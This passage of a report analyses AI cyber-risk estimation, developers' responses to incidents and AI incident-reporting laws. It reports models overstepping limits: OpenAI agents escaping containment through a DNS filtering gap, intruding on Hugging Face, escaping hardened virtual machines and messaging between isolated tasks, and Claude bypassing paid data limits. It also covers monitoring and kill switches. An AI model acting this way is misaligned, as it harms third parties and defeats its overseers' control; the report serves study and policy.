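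Employees therefore open 3.8% of all emails sent (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05). If tests of a new model suggest that attackers could make 90% of their emails convincing, this rises to about 5.5%. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from an incident. Once an employee has opened a malicious email, the probability that it was convincing is 95%, up from 60% before anyone knew the outcome.

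Incident data can also correct an expert's estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample, with a larger sample for a more confident expert. In the loss example, suppose the expert's 8% chance of success counts as four successes in 50 attempts. An agency then reports 20 real attempts, five of them successful. The combined estimate is 9 out of 70, or 12.9%, which raises the expected yearly loss from $72 million to about $116 million. If the agency had missed another 20 attempts, all failures, including them would lower the estimate to 10% and the expected loss to $90 million.

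For phishing, the evidence is plentiful but hard to combine. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on 54% of fully automated AI phishing emails, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. A network that included only the first result would greatly overstate the danger to an organisation that uses such a filter.

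They also cite an industry count in which phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. This is poor evidence about AI, because almost half of that period predates ChatGPT's release. They warn that security firms may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell their products.

Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks can model a catastrophe that has never happened, since researchers can map the conditions that would lead to one. Researchers can build the network's structure this way, but for an unprecedented event its probabilities come mostly from expert judgement. The paper acknowledges that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities, and its own phishing network is only an illustration.

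### Growth in attacks or growth in reporting

Published cases undercount attacks, but they would still show the right growth if the same share of attacks were always noticed and published. The number of published cases is the number of attacks multiplied by that share. Because the share changes over time, an analyst has to divide the growth factor for published cases by the growth factor for the share to find the true growth in attacks.

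The ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 cases for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It also counts the cases in which AI carried out attack tasks semi-autonomously or on its own.

| | All cases | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 to 17 November | 177 | 79 |
| 2026 at a yearly rate | 201 | 90 |
| Growth in published cases | 2.5 times | 6.9 times |
| True growth if the chance of publication doubled | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |
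| True growth if the chance of publication halved | 5.0 times | 13.8 times |

Nobody knows how the chance that AI use gets reported has changed. It may have risen because investigators now look for AI and journalists want such stories. It may have fallen for minor cases, since a firm has little reason to mention that a criminal used a chatbot when most criminals do. To account for all the growth, the chance would have to have risen by a factor of 2.5 for all cases, which is quite possible, or by a factor of 6.9 for cases in which AI carried out attack work, which is harder to believe.

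The mix of cases provides another check. AI did attack work in 16% of the cases in 2025 and 45% in 2026. If better reporting had affected every kind of case equally, this share wouldn't have changed. Reporting could explain the whole shift only if the chance of publication rose about four times as much for these cases as for the others. It probably did rise somewhat more for them, because an attack run by AI makes a better story. Still, the shift towards AI doing more of the work is better supported than the growth in the total number of cases.

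However, thirteen is a small number. Even if reporting hadn't changed, random variation would make the counts compatible with growth of anywhere from about 4 to 12 times.

Late reports bias the trend in the opposite direction. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) notes that simple corrections assume that delays stay the same over time.

 

GTG-1002 took two months to become public, so some 2026 cases were almost certainly still unpublished on 17 November. If only 80% of the 2026 cases that will eventually become public had done so by then, the yearly rate would be about 252 cases, and the growth in published cases would be 3.1 times.

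The ledger's count tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 27 to 80, but OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike saw a rise of only 89% over the same period. The OECD entry also covers attacks on AI tools, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the missing cases from the overlap between two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose AI companies know of 60 attacks, a national agency knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The companies have then caught 12 of the agency's 40, or 30%. If they catch 30% of all attacks, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200, of which 112 are on neither list. (These numbers are invented.)

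The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Severe attacks probably break this assumption, because they are widely noticed. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more advanced version of the method to deaths at sea. It found that records captured 62–81% of deaths but only 53–72% of fatal incidents, and that more severe incidents were more likely to be reported. The same pattern in cyber incidents would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Withheld victim names have the opposite effect, because analysts then fail to recognise that two reports describe the same attack. The ledger can't supply the overlap, because when two publishers report an attack, the second may have learned of it from the first.

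### Missing denominators

The chance of success is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but most failed attempts are usually missing from the records. If an agency knows of eight successes and two failures, the success rate looks like 80%. If another 90 attempts failed unnoticed, the actual rate was 8%. An analyst who used 80% in the loss formula with the correct number of attempts would then overstate the loss tenfold.

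The right denominator depends on the question. Suppose an AI company finds 100 attackers among 100 million users in one year and 200 among 300 million in the next. The rate per user has fallen by a third, but the number of attackers has doubled. An analyst estimating the harm to victims needs the number of attackers, while one comparing two companies' safeguards needs a rate and ideally also the number of people who tried to misuse each model and gave up.

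Shares can mislead in the same way. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A wave of articles about new products would lower that share even if AI had become no safer. Anthropic's 832-account study lists growth in the number of actors using AI for cyber operations as a finding, but the figure it gives there is the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, which could rise even if the number of actors fell.

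### Rare severe losses and quiet periods

The last factor, loss per success, is often the hardest to estimate. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found 13,808 breaches over 13 years for which nobody had disclosed how many records were exposed. Investigators who can trace the money may still see only a little of it. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced nearly all the payments to DeadBolt, ransomware that locks storage devices, and found 39 times as much revenue as it would have found from the usual starting data. Ransom payments also exclude the victims' lost business and repair costs.

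A few disasters can account for most of the total loss. If 999 of 1,000 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is $1.1 million. An analyst who studies 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the $1 billion attack and concluding that the average is $100,000, one-eleventh of the true figure. Adding more data of the same kind improves the estimate only slowly. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

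When serious incidents are rare, a period without one is also hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 20% chance that a serious incident becomes public within three months, and if it isn't, there will be no such incident. If three months pass without one, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 44%, because that outcome was likely either way. The probability would fall further if the developer had good monitoring and attackers had already had plenty of time to adopt the model.

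If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If a developer finds no intrusions in 10,000 runs and its search would have caught any that occurred, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,300. If the search finds only one intrusion in five, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 670, and a million further runs could include 1,500 intrusions. These estimates also assume that future runs resemble past ones, which stops being true when the developer releases a stronger model or gives it new tools.

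### The case against numbers, and the reply

Some researchers doubt that anyone should assign probabilities to these risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves "radical uncertainty", in which people can't imagine all the relevant events. Ordinary risk analysis starts from a list of possible outcomes, and its probabilities have no firm basis if that list is incomplete.

A more practical objection is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants also worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Using simulated experts is circular, because an AI is then estimating how dangerous AI is. And as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, analysts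 will have fewer recent attacks without AI to use as a baseline, and may have to rely on trials with recruited participants.

One developer has made a similar case. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), states that the tests then available couldn't supply a permanent list of numerical measures for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company relies on expert deliberation instead. The paper argues that the company could still publish its current tests and cut-offs and improve them later.

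The best argument for putting numbers on risk is that a decision requires an estimate anyway. A committee that calls a risk "low" has made an estimate, but outsiders can't tell which factor they disagree with. If the committee says that 150 attackers will each try six times a year, a critic with better data can correct the number of attackers.

Some conclusions also hold even when an estimate is far off. In the invented example, a safeguard that stops 30% of attackers lowers the yearly loss from $72 million to $50 million, while one that cuts the chance of success from 8% to 6% lowers it to $54 million. The first safeguard is better whether the average loss per success is $1 million or $39 million, because both results are multiplied by that same figure. By contrast, the claim that the yearly loss is below $100 million is wrong if the average loss per success is $1.5 million.

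Jackson and colleagues' workshop report recommends using several risk models with different assumptions, and treats agreement on the ranking of safeguards as useful even when the total risk estimates differ. This is sensible if the models are independent, but two models that take their estimates from the same benchmarks and simulated experts could agree and both be wrong.

The objection from radical uncertainty is more convincing for new kinds of attack than for phishing or ransomware, for which there are years of data. An analyst can describe a new kind of attack but leave it out of the total, as long as the total is marked as incomplete. The EU's code of practice allows for this mixture because it accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The same paper lists combining test results, usage data,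 incident reports and uplift studies in a single model as an unsolved problem.

Any estimate needs revising when its assumptions fail. The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much stronger model or a new kind of attack campaign, should prompt a revision, and that a fixed schedule alone isn't enough. To make this possible, analysts can record the source, date and confidence of each assumption. For example, an assumption that AI slows down state-sponsored spies would have needed review when Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002.

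## Using incident evidence in release and safeguard decisions

A revised risk estimate matters only if it can change what a developer does. Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will manage severe risks. Incident evidence can affect four decisions made under these frameworks: which harm scenarios to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the safeguards work, and when to reopen an assessment after release.

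Harm scenarios are the easiest to change. If a developer assumes that organisations have two weeks to install a patch before criminals can exploit the flaw, Google's discovery of exploit_agent, which automatically turned new patches into exploits, is a good reason to shorten that window to days or hours. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating scenarios continuously and using incident reports to inform their key assumptions.

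The Forum advises developers to base threshold decisions on several evaluations and other sources of evidence, because a single result is rarely conclusive. That is right for concluding that a model is below a threshold. But one well-documented incident can be enough to conclude that a model is above it, because incidents show the minimum a model can do, though not the maximum.

An incident can also show that the threshold itself is badly drawn, for instance if it covers only help to beginners and a skilled group does the damage. Lowering a threshold for that reason is easy to defend, but raising one just after a model has crossed it is much harder because the developer benefits from the change.

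What an incident shows about safeguards depends on whether they were active. A criminal who gets help from a released model has got past the safeguards that apply to customers. The intrusions during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are evidence about containment instead, because those safeguards were reduced or off.

### What the frameworks say about incidents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks. (The Forum's list of company thresholds from January 2026 includes a cyber entry for Anthropic, but this comes from an older version of the policy.)

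Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A serious incident isn't one of these triggers. Scheduled reports can include incidents as "other evidence we considered", but Anthropic decides whether to include them. Model-initiated incidents have a clearer place in these reports than misuse incidents because they bear on the threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic acts against cyber misuse, but it has made fewer public commitments about when it must do so.

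OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers cyber risk. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI may not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. An incident can be evidence that the risks are no longer sufficiently small, but the framework doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

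OpenAI also has a framework for meeting Californian and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, employees, users or automated monitoring can flag an incident, and a response team then investigates its cause, scope and impact and contains it. At least every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations raise the risk. As at Anthropic, these triggers are changes to the model, so an attack that reveals an existing ability nobody had noticed would not clearly trigger a revision.

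The Forum quotes Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold as uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Incident evidence matters more under this wording, because capability tests alone can't measure expected harm. But "additional" doesn't specify whether Google's baseline is no AI or rival models.

A developer that follows the EU's code of practice has to reassess its framework when incidents point to unacceptable risk. Developers without this duty should specify in their own frameworks which incidents trigger a reassessment. Otherwise, they might not reassess until the next scheduled report, which could be months away.

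### Decisions that followed incidents

On 20 July 2026, a day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped staff from using a model built for long tasks. The model had got around its restrictions. Testing before internal deployment had missed these failures, so OpenAI built new evaluations from them. It also replayed a small set of the past cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

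Any developer can test its safeguards by replaying old cases before it restores access, and doing so takes little effort. The test is weaker because the designers of the safeguards already knew the cases. The severity ratings are also open to dispute. In one "low-severity" case, the model had no good reason to access other employees' machines but tried and failed to log in to them, which is a mild version of what happened to Hugging Face.

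OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level, and adds that rapid internal progress made the work more urgent. It describes several separate measures:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then cleared each type of work individually.
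- It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools.

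The incident led to the first measure, and the capability finding led to the last step of the third. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to both, so outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have been enough to cause it. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring, and that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

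The next pause is the clearest example of an incident leading to a decision, because OpenAI had written down the assumptions it was relying on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's safety case for one training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups, which convert web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot. This showed that the first assumption was false, and OpenAI stopped the run. It later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

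Some news reports implied a different cause for the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The disclosure may have added pressure, but the article's only evidence for this is the timing, and OpenAI's own explanation is more specific. The timing suggests that the wider pause began about five days after the escape, although OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

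OpenAI then moved frontier training offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for a developer to find such weaknesses itself, but finding three kinds is also a reason to expect more.

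OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises the safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a "kill switch" had failed in September. This failure may have led to the new system, though that is an inference from the order of events.

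The company also held back a release that autumn. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI didn't name an incident as the reason for the delay. But persistence on seemingly impossible tasks was one of the patterns it had found behind the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation may have made it stricter about this trait.

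Anthropic made its changes in smaller steps. In August, it blamed its incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It changed its containment, its monitoring and its practices for outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing limits on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions but responded more broadly, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

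This makes sense if the decision depended on what the cases had in common and not on how much damage each did. If a model keeps working around restrictions in ordinary tasks, fixing one test at a time won't help much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in cyber tests. This makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic found these problems by looking at how models treated real websites, and an offline test can't show much about that.

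To counter misuse by customers, Anthropic has introduced new misuse detectors, blocking of some requests and a verification programme for defenders. Blocking needs to be paired with verification because most people who ask about hacking are probably not criminals. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 cyber requests is malicious, and that a filter stops 90% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 malicious ones and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 96% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Hugging Face's staff had legitimate requests blocked in this way when commercial models refused to analyse the logs of the attack on them.

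### When to resume

Companies describe their reasons for pausing in more detail than their conditions for resuming. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports that a search for any framework stating what must be true before work restarts found mostly circular phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The closest proposal, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing but doesn't define adequate safety for each capability.

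OpenAI's conditions in September were better than that. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more adversarial testing. An outsider could in principle check the first condition, but the second doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so an hour would satisfy it as well as a month. OpenAI could have stated how much effort the testers would put in and which findings would prolong the pause. It moved towards such a rule on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" in the paper, so it doesn't yet claim to meet the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

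### A decision table

The table suggests a default response to five kinds of evidence. It assumes that analysts have verified the incident well enough to act on.

| Evidence | Re-test | Change | Pause or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New misuse pattern, such as turning patches into exploits | Current models on the hardest stage of the pattern; safeguards against the same requests, including requests split across accounts | Harm scenario, misuse detectors, blocking rules, access for verified defenders | Restrict the feature attackers rely on if the safeguards fail and a repair will take time |
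| New autonomy level, such as AI running several more stages alone | Whole attack chains, with long time limits and several attempts | Threshold judgement; estimates of attackers and attempts; limits on long unattended runs | Hold any more capable model until the threshold judgement is complete |
| Incident on a competitor's or open-weight model | The same task on the developer's own models, with safeguards on and off | Scenarios and the baseline for uplift; signs to look for in provider telemetry | Restrict only if the developer's model can do the same and its safeguards don't prevent it |
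| Model-initiated incident | Replays from points in the transcript; containment; similar past runs | Network controls, monitoring, instructions, and training if the replays point to the model | Pause all runs with the same set-up at once; resume on written conditions |
| Near miss | The barrier that stopped it, and what would have followed without that barrier | If a safeguard worked, add the attempt to its test set; if luck did, make the changes for a completed incident | If luck prevented the harm, pause the affected activity until the gap is closed |

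The pause column is based on how easily a developer can undo each step. Stopping a test for a day does little harm, so a plausible alert is enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model that many businesses depend on does real damage, including to defenders, so the developer needs stronger evidence that the model contributed to the incident and that a narrower restriction would fail.

Some incidents fit two rows. In September, OpenAI's agent took an unapproved action, but it reached only a public chatbot and did no reported damage. The network barrier had already failed, so what the agent happened to look for probably limited the harm more than any safeguard did. OpenAI's broad pause was therefore reasonable, even though a response based on damage alone would have been much smaller.

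Analysts will also see weak evidence, such as a security firm's guess that a model wrote some malware. They can still run the re-tests, which harm nobody, and leave the other two columns until the evidence improves. Developers can't add safeguards to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so any restriction has to come before release.

### The argument that a release adds little risk

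If attackers can already do something with a rival's model, releasing another model with the same ability may add little risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis and defines it as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its policy also makes the broader argument that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI allowed for a similar argument in April 2025, when it announced that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

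Incidents give this argument some support. For example, one attacker switched to DeepSeek after Western services refused offensive tasks. Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders, who may need it more than criminals who have other options.

But an incident shows only that a rival's model worked once, for one attacker, which doesn't establish that it can carry out "the same attacks" as the new model. The rival model may succeed once in ten attempts where the new one succeeds every time, or it may need an expert to correct it. A developer that relies on the argument should run both models on the same tasks, with their safeguards on, and compare success rates, cost and the skill a user needs.

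Small additions also accumulate. In the invented example, AI-assisted attackers succeed in 8% of attempts and cause an expected loss of $72 million a year. A new model that raises the success rate to 9% adds $9 million, an increase of one eighth. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds an eighth to the current total, the expected loss reaches about $130 million a year. Each developer could truthfully call its contribution modest, even though it would have raised the baseline for the next developer.

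A serious attack with a rival's model can be used to argue for or against caution. It is evidence that the harm scenario is realistic, but it also raises the baseline risk, which makes the developer's own release seem to add less. Reporting both the total risk and the added risk prevents a developer from quietly choosing the more convenient one. Anthropic promises to report both and to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. However, Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a decision about cyber risk alone might never reach them on these grounds.

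Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite of the policy broke commitments people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI still thinks that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of changing the policy, but it doesn't show that any particular release adds little risk.

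The argument is weakest for incidents that a model initiates. Withholding one company's model may prevent few attacks by criminals, because they can switch to another company's. But when a model breaks out of its developer's own test, there is no attacker who could have switched models. Hugging Face would have been safer in July if OpenAI had contained its agents, whatever other companies' models could do.

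## Deciding whether an incident must be reported, and to whom

A developer that discovers a break-in by its model has a few days, and sometimes only hours, to work out which authorities it must tell. Four laws on advanced AI models set out its duties, which the table summarizes. In most cases, whether it must report an incident depends on how these laws define their terms.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
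|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
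| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
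| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, urgent 24-hour reports go to the authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes the state laws as apparently coordinated, with the same scope, definitions and core duties. An incident that falls outside one law is therefore usually outside the other two as well.

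### California's SB 53

The statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
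- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a person did it.

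Few cyberattacks cause that much damage. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took data from about 200 customers of a software provider, and that attack would have reached the threshold only if customers lost more than $5 million each on average. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The oversight condition narrows the definition further, because an AI-assisted attack that people closely supervise may not be a critical safety incident even if it causes $2 billion in damage.

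Under the reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, the state's form has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A victim or outside researcher who suspects a model was involved in an incident can tell the state without waiting for the developer.

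Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against a large developer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but doesn't face this penalty.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting threshold is so high, some summaries may cover one incident or none. If the only incident is well known, anonymising the summary will do little to conceal which one it was.

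### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses California's four categories almost word for word. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The new office can also write rules that require more, including information from after an incident, so New York's reports may eventually contain more than California's four fields.

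The most useful difference between the New York and California rules is when the reporting period starts. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Its statute doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends.

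Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the reasonable-belief test. The governor and legislature finalized the law in July 2026, and reporting begins in January, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so an auditor may find an incident that the company should have reported.

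### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's reporting duty covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which requires providers to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures.

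DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident. An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, must lead directly or indirectly to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

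The law firm notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms undefined or vague. The definition is also awkward for cyber incidents. It refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models, and it has no category for intrusions, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. A signatory has two days to make its first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For companies that haven't signed, the only deadline is "without undue delay". A signatory's report should describe the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and the root cause, which makes it much more like a real investigation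 than California's four fields.

The penalties differ even more. A company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million under the AI Act, compared with up to $1 million for one violation in California.

The Commission has also published draft guidance on a related duty, Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those used in medicine or recruitment. The guidance suggests how the Commission reads the shared definition, though it doesn't bind model providers under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that an indirect link between the AI and the harm is enough. If an AI gets a medical analysis wrong and a later clinical decision based on it harms the patient, the provider must report it. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* adds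 that harm through "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can count, and that breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and on a large scale.

None of the four laws requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI notified Hugging Face, and Anthropic tried to reach the organisations Claude had broken into, but neither company owed them that notice under these duties. (Contracts and other laws may still require one.)

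### What victims must report

Victims have their own duties, and most of these are older than the laws on AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, item 1.05) | Listed companies | A cyber incident the company judges to be material to investors | Four business days after that judgement |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |
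| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential and important services | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU DORA regulation | Banks and other financial firms | A major technology incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | A breach likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours |

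CIRCIA's reporting deadlines don't apply until the final rule from CISA, the US cyber agency, takes effect. Congress passed the law in 2022, and CISA later moved its target for the rule to May 2026. In the EU, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to create a single portal for incident reports and to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours. Anyone handling an incident should check the latest official text of both the US rule and the EU proposal.

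The same attack can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the AI Act has provisions to limit duplicate reports, but these help AI providers and do little for a bank whose network has been breached.

None of the five laws lists the use of AI among the facts a victim must report. A victim can mention it anyway, for instance when describing the attackers' techniques under CIRCIA or the likely root cause under NIS2. National forms may also cover more than the laws require, but unless they cover AI use, an agency could receive thousands of reports and still be unable to count the AI-enabled cases. Adding one question about AI use, with the answers "yes", "no", "suspected" and "unknown" and a space for the evidence, would fix much of this.

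### Three cases under every rule

The table applies the rules to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the events at RubyGems, and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. It treats all the laws as if they had been in force and assumes that the models exceed the compute thresholds.

| Rule | OpenAI and Hugging Face | RubyGems | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Below the threshold, according to the state; arguable under the deception category | Probably not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
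| New York and Illinois | Same test as California, with less time | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI reported it; whether it had to is in dispute | No formal report; depends on what the agents did | Possibly reportable if it did serious harm in the EU |
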